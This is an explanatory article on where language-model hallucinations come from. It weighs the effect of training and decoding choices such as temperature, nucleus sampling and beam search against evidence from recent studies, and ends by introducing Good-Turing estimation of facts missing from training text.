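# Inference and generalisation as causes of hallucination in language models

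## How does a language model produce an answer, and when is it ungrounded?

A language model is a computer system that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large models of this kind and build their answers by repeating that prediction, often hundreds of times. Much of what they write is true, but they sometimes state, fluently and in detail, something they had no basis for, such as an invented date of birth or a court case that never happened. Researchers call this hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of work on large language models (LLMs), sorts its causes by the stage at which they enter: the data, the training that fits a model to the data, and inference. Inference here means running a finished model to generate text, not drawing conclusions from premises.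 It is harder than it may seem to determine how much hallucination arises during inference and how much comes from training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test run on 11 May 2025 on DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone can download and run. The prompt was "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, is the paper's first author. In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong (the right date is in autumn), and the prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it. A model can "know" a birthday only in the sense that its training or its prompt makes the right date much more probable than the others. *Speech and Language Processing*, a draft textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), treats such words only as convenient shorthand.

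### Tokens and probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most common words are single tokens. Other languages are split into smaller pieces: Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A common method of building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, to give dcddc. It then replaces dc with e, to give ede. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

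Given the text so far, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with next to nothing for the rest. If "all" comes next, the model computes a fresh distribution for the longer phrase, and now "the" gets 0.77. Multiplying along the way gives the probability of the whole continuation "all the", which is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same holds for a text of any length:

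P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the bar means "given". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

Any distribution over whole texts breaks down into next-token distributions, which multiply back into the whole. This is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about language. Kalai and colleagues therefore give little weight to the common complaint that a model errs because it is "only" predicting the next word. From a purely statistical point of view, which leaves aside the work of computing the probabilities, they find this no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. On this view, a model's errors depend on how good its probabilities are.

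The formula applies to the birthday too. A date such as 15-06 is a short sequence of tokens, so the model assigns a probability to it and to every other date, whether or not its training data included anything relevant to Kalai. It also assigns a probability to "I don't know".

### What training puts into the probabilities

A model's probabilities come mostly from pretraining. Developers run text through the network (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3) and have it predict each token from the ones before. They adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In the example above, if the text reads "so long and thanks for all", the penalty for "all" is 0.82, using natural logarithms. If the text had "that" instead of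 "all", the penalty would be 2.53.

The training penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent writing and has to approximate their distribution. Baptista and colleagues define the probabilities that the model is meant to match by all the text available on Earth, of which developers use a large sample. So if a true sentence and a false one appear equally often in the same contexts, training pushes the model towards both equally. The model does tend to favour true statements, but only because people write them down more often or more consistently. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted in this way can be expected to produce some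 errors even if its training corpus contains none.

No corpus includes every prompt that a user might type, so a language model has to generalise, which means applying patterns learned from training examples to new cases. Baptista and colleagues explain that the network can do this because it turns each token into a list of numbers, or a point in space, and uses the same parameters for every context. This lets it interpolate between contexts that were in its training data and contexts that weren't. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model trained on many questions about who wrote which book, each with its answer, can learn that an author's name tends to follow such a question. It will then apply this pattern to a book whose question it never saw in that form. The name itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the many pages that mention Darwin together with *The Origin of Species*.

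A model's probabilities can be calibrated without being informative. Calibration is the agreement between assigned probabilities and actual frequencies, which Kalai and colleagues explain with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance, and so on for every other figure. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and announces 30 per cent every morning, is also calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model that gives each date in the calendar a probability of 1/365 is calibrated about a stranger's birthday. If the software then prints one of those dates, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The output doesn't show the probability, so a reader can't distinguish such a date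 from one that the model had almost memorised.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity, presumably because lists of such requests are common in ordinary text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses (1.5 million examples for DeepSeek-V3). In a typical pipeline, they then train it on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and finally reward it for correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

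All of this shifts the next-token distribution away from the plain frequencies of text. It also adds something closer to a judgment of answers, though ranking one answer above another does not label it as true. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from a preference dataset, in which a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred response falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

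### From probabilities to words

A trained model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate procedure called decoding uses such distributions to produce an answer. As Jurafsky and Martin describe the process, the software joins the user's question to the developer's standing instructions, splits the result into tokens and runs the network, which returns a next-token distribution. The decoding procedure picks one token from it. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

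Baptista and colleagues note that the procedure may be deterministic or random. A deterministic procedure should give the same answer whenever the prompt is the same, but a random one can return 15-06 on one attempt and 01-01 on the next, even though what the model has learned has not changed.

Once the software has appended a token, that token becomes part of the context, so the network computes the next distribution from both the user's words and its own earlier output. In pretraining, the context was always real text. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training models to look further ahead, explains that in training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own predictions would have been different, while in use it has only the tokens it produced itself for the earlier part of its answer. The generation loop has no step that checks those tokens.

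### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its use for language models to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document doesn't support, even a true one. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but note that another common definition is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A usable definition has to cover both meanings, so a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the model's sources do not support.

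Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination assumes a reference to check claims against (a document, a database, the real world), a view of how much of that reference bears on the question, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. On their account, a model hallucinates if it makes a claim that is false by that standard. In their opening example, a passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the policy gives priority to the passage, but correct if it gives priority to the real world.

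A slightly different notion, the ungrounded answer, is more useful for studying causes. An answer is ungrounded if it has no basis in the training data, the prompt or valid reasoning, even if it happens to be true. Valid reasoning counts as a basis because a correct answer need not appear in any document. If a model adds 457 and 3 by a sound method and gets 460, its answer has a basis even if that sum was never in its training text.

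The dates that DeepSeek-V3 returned were false, as ungrounded answers usually are, but a fourth attempt could have produced the correct one. OpenAI points out that a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on enough questions will get some right. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues would count a correct guess as a hallucination, because both require a false claim. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a study of training methods that protect personal data, would count it, because it defines hallucination by whether the training data support a claim, not by whether the claim is true. That definition is better for finding causes, because the same process produces both correct and incorrect guesses. It is harder to apply, because showing that an answer lacks support requires searching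 the training data, which few developers publish, while marking an answer false requires only the right answer. Researchers therefore often have to use counts of false answers in place of counts of ungrounded ones.

An answer that contradicts a supplied document is a different kind of failure, because the model had the information it needed and did not follow it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company took in $2.1 billion in a quarter when analysts had expected $2.3 billion, but a model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. Researchers often call this an intrinsic hallucination and use "extrinsic" for a statement that the source neither supports nor rules out. In this older usage, which Liu and colleagues describe, an extrinsic hallucination may well be true, but Kalai and colleagues use the word for statements that contradict the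 training data or external reality.

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" because a false statement by a model has little in common with a false perception. One replacement is "confabulation". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies this term more narrowly, to answers given without sufficient knowledge. Such answers come out arbitrary or inconsistent when someone repeats the question, as the three dates did. The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

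### Where the birthday could have lost its basis

Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that a single error may have causes at several stages, and the birthday error could have arisen at any of four points. Kalai and colleagues report the dates but not the probabilities behind them, so we can't tell from the example which of the four was decisive.

The error may have originated in training. If the training text never gave Kalai's birthday, or gave it only once in 14.8 trillion tokens, the distribution for the first token may have held no information about Kalai. The network would still have learned what a date looks like. All three outputs are valid dates in the format the prompt requested, so the model generalised the form of the answer, but it would have had nothing from which to generalise the content. Changing how the software picks tokens could not fix such an error, because every date it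 could produce would be a guess.

The error could also come from how the model chooses a token. If the model had learned the date fairly well, it might give the right answer a probability of 60 per cent (an invented figure) and spread the rest over other dates. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities would still produce a wrong date about four times in ten, and the fault would lie with the random draw, not the learned distribution. The DeepSeek app gave three different answers to one prompt, which suggests that chance played some part. But with a 60 per cent chance of being right each time, three independent answers would all be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, whereas a model guessing blindly would almost always get all three wrong. Three attempts are weak evidence, but they fit somewhat better with the model not having learned the date than with an unlucky draw.

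The model's own earlier words are also part of its input, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. The requested format puts the day first, so after the software had appended "15", the network was computing a month to follow a day that no user or document had supplied. If the day was wrong, any month would complete a false answer. That reply is too short for the error to spread further, but in a biography, a wrong date of birth might lead to a wrong age at graduation and a wrong age at a first job, each consistent with the date. Such later statements do have a basis in the text given to the model, but that basis is the model's own mistake.

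Finally, the model could have declined to answer. Researchers call this abstention, and OpenAI treats it as a third outcome alongside accurate answers and errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates can still give the token string "I don't know" a higher probability than any single date. Whether it does so depends largely on post-training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models discourage abstaining because they give no credit for it. DeepSeek-V3 could have responded correctly without knowing the birthday, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

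## Is randomness in choosing words to blame?

DeepSeek-V3 returned three different birthdays for one prompt, so chance played some part in which answer it gave. Always taking the most probable token would remove that chance, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) describes this as the conventional wisdom for factual work. Whether it helps depends on how probable the model makes the true answer compared with the alternatives.

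### Temperature, greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search

The network's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Any other T has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top token, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

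*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and draws from that set. With p = 0.9, the set may hold one token where that token is very likely and hundreds where many words would fit. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens each time. Developers often combine either method with a temperature, usually between 0.6 and 1.0 by default according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

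Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text, because it fixes one token at a time. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first token and B a probability of 0.4. After A, two continuations have a probability of 0.5 each. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the text beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the k most probable partial texts at every step. With k = 2 it would find the more probable text here, and with k = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding.

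### When less randomness helps

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers to a question, each one token long, and only the second is true. At temperature 1, the model is right 30 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so the true answer's share falls to 0.09 / 0.38, or about 24 per cent. Under greedy decoding, the model always gives the first answer, so in this case it can give the true one only because of the random draw.

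The same changes help if the first answer is the true one. Nucleus sampling, also shown in the table, does well in both cases because it removes a false answer and keeps the true one. The table also includes a model that has no information about a birthday.

| Rule | True answer has 0.3 | True answer has 0.5 | 365 equally likely dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 32% | 42% | 0.27% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 50% | 0.27% |
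| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.27% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 24% | 66% | 0.27% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0.27% |

No decoding rule helps when all 365 dates are equally probable. Changing the temperature leaves the probabilities equal. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 throws out 73 dates, and the right one is as likely as any other to be among them. Greedy decoding has to break the tie somehow and then prints the same date every time, which may look more like knowledge but is still a guess.

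Over many questions, a lower temperature should help a model whose probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a thousand questions have the same pattern of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the top answer is true for 500 of them, the second for 300 and the third for 200. Greedy decoding gets 500 right. Sampling at temperature 1 gets 0.5 × 500 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 200 = 380 right, which is 120 fewer, and temperature 0.5 gets about 421. But greedy decoding still gets 500 wrong, and no rule that uses only these probabilities can do better on average. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, without testing it, that in industrial uses a low temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't repair missing or wrong associations in the model's parameters.

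So the useful measure is how many errors disappear when the randomness does.

### The evidence against sampling in older models

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue passages from web pages. When they drew each token from the full probability distribution, the text became incoherent. A news story about unicorns in the Andes soon turned to cattle "called Bolivian Cavalleros". The researchers blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive too much probability. Even a small tail matters in a long text. If, for illustration, it holds 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing from it at least once in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

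Beam search avoided the tail altogether, but it continued the unicorn story by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, the phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, so a method that always picks high-probability text can get stuck in a loop. They proposed nucleus sampling as a compromise, but they judged it by how closely its text resembled human writing and did not check whether its statements were true.

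Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They gave base models a sentence to continue and compared the continuation with Wikipedia. Their main measure was the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. When a model with 530 billion parameters continued true sentences, this error rate was 33.3 per cent with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 20.9 per cent with greedy decoding. The gap was between 12 and 15 percentage points for all five model sizes tested, the smallest with 126 million parameters.

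Repetition also rose, from 0.13 per cent of the largest model's outputs to 15.88 per cent. This complicates the comparison, because a repetitive text has fewer chances to introduce a wrong name. The measure also counts a true name as an error if the article omits it. Still, it agreed fairly well with an expert's fact-checking of 200 continuations (a correlation of −0.77, negative because more entity errors went with fewer texts judged factual). The effect of sampling on this model was probably real, though 12 points may overstate it.

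Lee and colleagues then examined the errors that remained under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In continuing a text about the film *The Best of Me*, the model generated Gayle Forman's name as the author of the original novel. Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel, and Forman writes similar books. The model also generated the claim that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister, which Lee and colleagues classed as simple fabrication. They attributed both kinds of error to wrong associations between things that appear in similar contexts in the training data.

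They also proposed a compromise, factual-nucleus sampling. The idea is that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, where almost anything could follow, but more harm later. "Samuel Witwer's father is" isn't false yet, while the words after it can easily make it so. The rule therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, restarting at 1 with each new sentence, λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks, and ω is a floor that stops the rule from turning into greedy decoding. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first token comes from the top 90 per cent of the distribution, the second from the top 81 per cent, and every token from the twelfth onwards from the top 30 per cent. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, these settings reduced entity errors from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, close to the 39.9 per cent for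 greedy decoding. Repetition was 7.1 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent for greedy decoding.

In the same paper, which is the study most often cited against sampling, changing what the model had learned helped at least as much as changing how it picked words. Lee and colleagues trained the 530-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title in front of each sentence and counting only the model's predictions for the second half of the sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, this lowered the error rate from 33.3 to 18.3 per cent, a slightly larger improvement than greedy decoding had given the original model, and with almost no repetition. Adding factual-nucleus sampling lowered it to 14.5 per cent.

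### Searching harder for the likeliest text

If randomness were the main problem, a thorough search for the most probable text should also find the most accurate text. Sometimes it does. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a model with 406 million parameters to summarise news articles from two standard collections, CNN/DM and XSum. People then checked 200 summaries from each collection for factual errors. The percentages of summaries with no errors were as follows.

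| Rule | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 81.5 | 32.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 92.5 | 45.0 |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 98.0 | 43.5 |

Sampling came last on both collections. Beam search gave the best results on CNN/DM but did no better than greedy decoding on XSum. Results differed far more between the collections than between any two decoding rules. The training examples may be part of the reason. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70 per cent of reference summaries contain hallucinations. A model trained on such summaries learns to add unsupported details, which can then be the most probable continuation.

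Widening the beam showed that a summary's probability is only loosely related to its accuracy. With more candidates, the list included more faithful summaries, as judged by automatic measures, but the summary that the model ranked first improved only slightly. Wan and colleagues improved accuracy more with a "lookahead" method, which drafts the rest of the summary for each candidate word, scores the draft against the article and adds that score to the word's log-probability. This raised the share of error-free XSum summaries from 43.5 to 56.5 per cent. The model could already write these better summaries, but it had not given them the highest probability.

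Machine translation systems normally use beam search, because the source sentence leaves little freedom in what to write. But Holtzman and colleagues report that translations got worse when Koehn and Knowles (2017) made the beam very wide, and when Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exactly for the single most probable translation. In an extreme case, GPT-2's two larger versions stopped at once and wrote nothing when given the unicorn prompt and a beam of 64 or more. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so an empty continuation can be more probable than any particular sentence, even if some sentence is almost certain to follow.

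There is evidence that the best rule for choosing words depends on the question. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 8,770 questions from biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. Rules that favour variety led to more hallucinations in professional fields, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, made hallucination worse in open-ended ones.

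### Does the effect survive in recent models?

One way to test the role of randomness is to ask a model the same questions at several temperatures. In an early study of this kind, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze gave nine models multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) seems to contradict this, but its experiment can't show how temperature affects the overall rate of error. It tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on factual questions at temperatures up to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and the smaller models lost more than 60 per cent of it in some cases. But the test used only questions that the model had answered correctly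 at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100 per cent and could only fall. In the worked example, this would mean keeping the questions where the true answer had a probability of 0.5 and dropping those where it had 0.3. That selection makes sense for the paper's aim, which was to measure how robust a model's factual knowledge is.

The best recent test of factual recall avoids this problem. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had no documents or search tools, and full marks required both answers. Pan and colleagues ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 with everything else unchanged:

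| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% |

Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off the random draw, changed complete recall by less than half a point, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Failed recall, which covers wrong answers as well as replies that gave no correct answer, fell slightly for three models and rose for the fourth. If the random draw caused a large share of the failures, turning it off should have removed far more of them.

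Roig tested a different skill, answering questions from documents supplied in the prompt. The documents described invented people and organisations, so Roig knew every correct answer in advance. Some questions were about things that appeared in no document, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. The test covered 35 open models, four temperatures from 0 to 1, and prompts of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of 90 comparisons. With the shortest prompts, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 70 between the best and worst models.

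Roig also reports that a higher temperature gave the lowest rate of fabrication in 53 per cent of the comparisons, and concludes that setting temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. That conclusion is too strong, because three of the four temperatures tested were above 0. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75 per cent of the time, and temperature 0 about 25 per cent. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in 47 per cent. A clearer drawback of greedy decoding was that, with long prompts, some models fell into endless loops up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. This looks much like the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

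Two smaller tests also found mostly small or unclear effects from temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), scores for similarity to the correct answer stayed within 0.01 to 0.02 for most models between temperatures 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's score dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a study of software that rewrites personal documents, found slightly fewer hallucinations from GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1 (1.80 on its detection measure) than at temperature 0 (2.48), but results varied so much between documents that this difference means little.

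Above temperature 1, some models break down. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on school mathematics and on harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. Almost all of the loss came from responses that ran to the length limit or never reached an answer, rather than from more wrong answers. In a sample from Llama 3.1 8B, every response that hit the limit at 1.3 was incoherent. Cutting off the tail of unlikely words restored most of the lost accuracy, but at 0.7 and 1.0 it brought no clear benefit to the models that had stayed stable. Newer models still have this unreliable tail, but it mostly produces gibberish, which a reader can spot, rather than plausible falsehoods. La Rosa's tasks needed several steps of reasoning, so the pattern might differ for plain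 recall.

Post-training probably contributes to this. Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama lost 38.

Outsiders cannot run such a test on many of the best-known commercial models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models gave users no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards. The evidence on recent models therefore comes almost entirely from open ones. Randomness accounts for perhaps one or two percentage points of the error rate in those models at the temperatures people use.

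### Answers that change and answers that stay

Repeated sampling is also a way to study errors. If a model gives a different answer each time, it probably has no firm basis for any of them. But answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's the capital, Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so a measure based on tokens would overstate the model's uncertainty.

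Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The software first draws several answers to the same question. It then uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. Finally it computes the entropy of the groups:

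H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. H rises as the answers are spread more evenly over different meanings. Three birthdays on three different dates give log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. An even spread over all 365 dates would give 5.90. The distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the worked example gives 1.03, whichever of the three answers is true. H can therefore help detect unreliable answers, but not identify the correct one.

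Farquhar and colleagues aim to catch confabulations in the narrow sense, such as the three birthdays. The flat distribution causes these errors, and their variation from draw to draw is only a symptom. A model with no information about a birthday gives a new date at each attempt when the software samples, and one fixed, equally baseless date when it doesn't. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high semantic entropy shows that a model is uncertain, but not whether it lacks the knowledge, failed to retrieve it or is badly calibrated. Blaming the draw would require showing that the model usually gives the right answer and happened to miss it this time.

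In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), raising the temperature did not consistently help the test detect hallucinations either, because some of the extra variety it produced in the answers had nothing to do with hallucination.

Errors that stay the same across samples are a more serious problem for the view that randomness is to blame. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 random samples. Semantic entropy is 0 for such an error, the same as for a fact that the model knows perfectly. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), tests with this definition gave semantic entropy a detection score of 0.88 on errors that varied, but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen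 wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, so it is weaker evidence than the finding that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, and in some cases became more common.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also cites an experiment by Ding (2026) with 50 samples per question. On difficult science questions where at least four in five of its answers agreed, GPT-4.1 was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. When Ding shuffled the order of the multiple-choice options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent, which suggests that the model had often been repeating a position in the list rather than an answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* finds that reasoning at length before answering makes a model's wrong answers more consistent. Farquhar acknowledged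 to the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Changing the temperature won't remove these mistakes, because the model gives the same wrong answer almost regardless of how the software picks its words.

### Using the model's earlier layers

Some methods that researchers call decoding do more than choose from a finished distribution. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each of which revises the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into a next-token distribution, but applying the same conversion to an earlier layer's output shows what the model would have predicted at that point.

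DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so it favours tokens whose scores rise between an earlier layer and the last one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked for the capital of Australia. An early layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.50 and Canberra 0.05, while the last layer gives Sydney 0.45 and Canberra 0.40. Greedy decoding picks Sydney, but a rule that compares the two layers picks Canberra, because its probability has grown eightfold while Sydney's has shrunk.

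Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, start from nearly the opposite idea, that hallucinations arise in the later layers. They noticed that removing certain later layers from Llama 3 8B improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their method, DeLask, computes the prediction at each layer and how it changed from the layer before. If a layer's change opposes the previous layer's change by more than a set threshold, DeLask treats that layer as suspect and mixes its output with that of the layer below. The proportions of the mix are meant to depend on how sharp the reversal is, but at the setting that scored best, the formula gives a nearly even mix whatever the reversal.

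DeLask improved Llama 3 8B on all nine measures in the paper, by 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The largest gain was on one of the two TruthfulQA scores, from 39.7 to 41.7 per cent. The paper also used TruthfulQA to compare settings, and the other TruthfulQA score fell below that of ordinary decoding in three of the nine settings tried. DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine measures with this model, although it had helped the older Llama 2 7B on four of them. These gains are small and depend on the model, so they are weak evidence for either theory about which layers are at fault.

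TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers. The software never draws a token at random, so a score can improve only if the probabilities do. If a change to the layers corrects a wrong answer without any new training, the network must already have held some of the information it needed, and lost or outweighed it before producing the final distribution. That failure happens during inference, but before the software chooses a word.

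## Why does a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

If turning off the random draw removes only a percentage point or two of a model's errors, most of the rest must come from the model's probabilities. Mistakes in the training text cause some of these errors, but removing all those mistakes would not prevent the others. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model can learn from only true sentences, predict text well and still produce falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how much its training text left out.

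The proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One of the paper's examples is "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", which nobody could check by reading about other people's lunches. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is different, because a model can learn how to compare numbers and then compare two that it has never seen together. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, a term that later work such as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) has kept, and they find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

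### Estimating what the training text left out

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common the facts missing from a collection of text are, without having to list them, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose ten training sentences each state a birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different local councillor's. Three of the ten sentences state a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 30 per cent. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore a 30 per cent chance that the next sentence of this kind states a birthday missing from the first ten.

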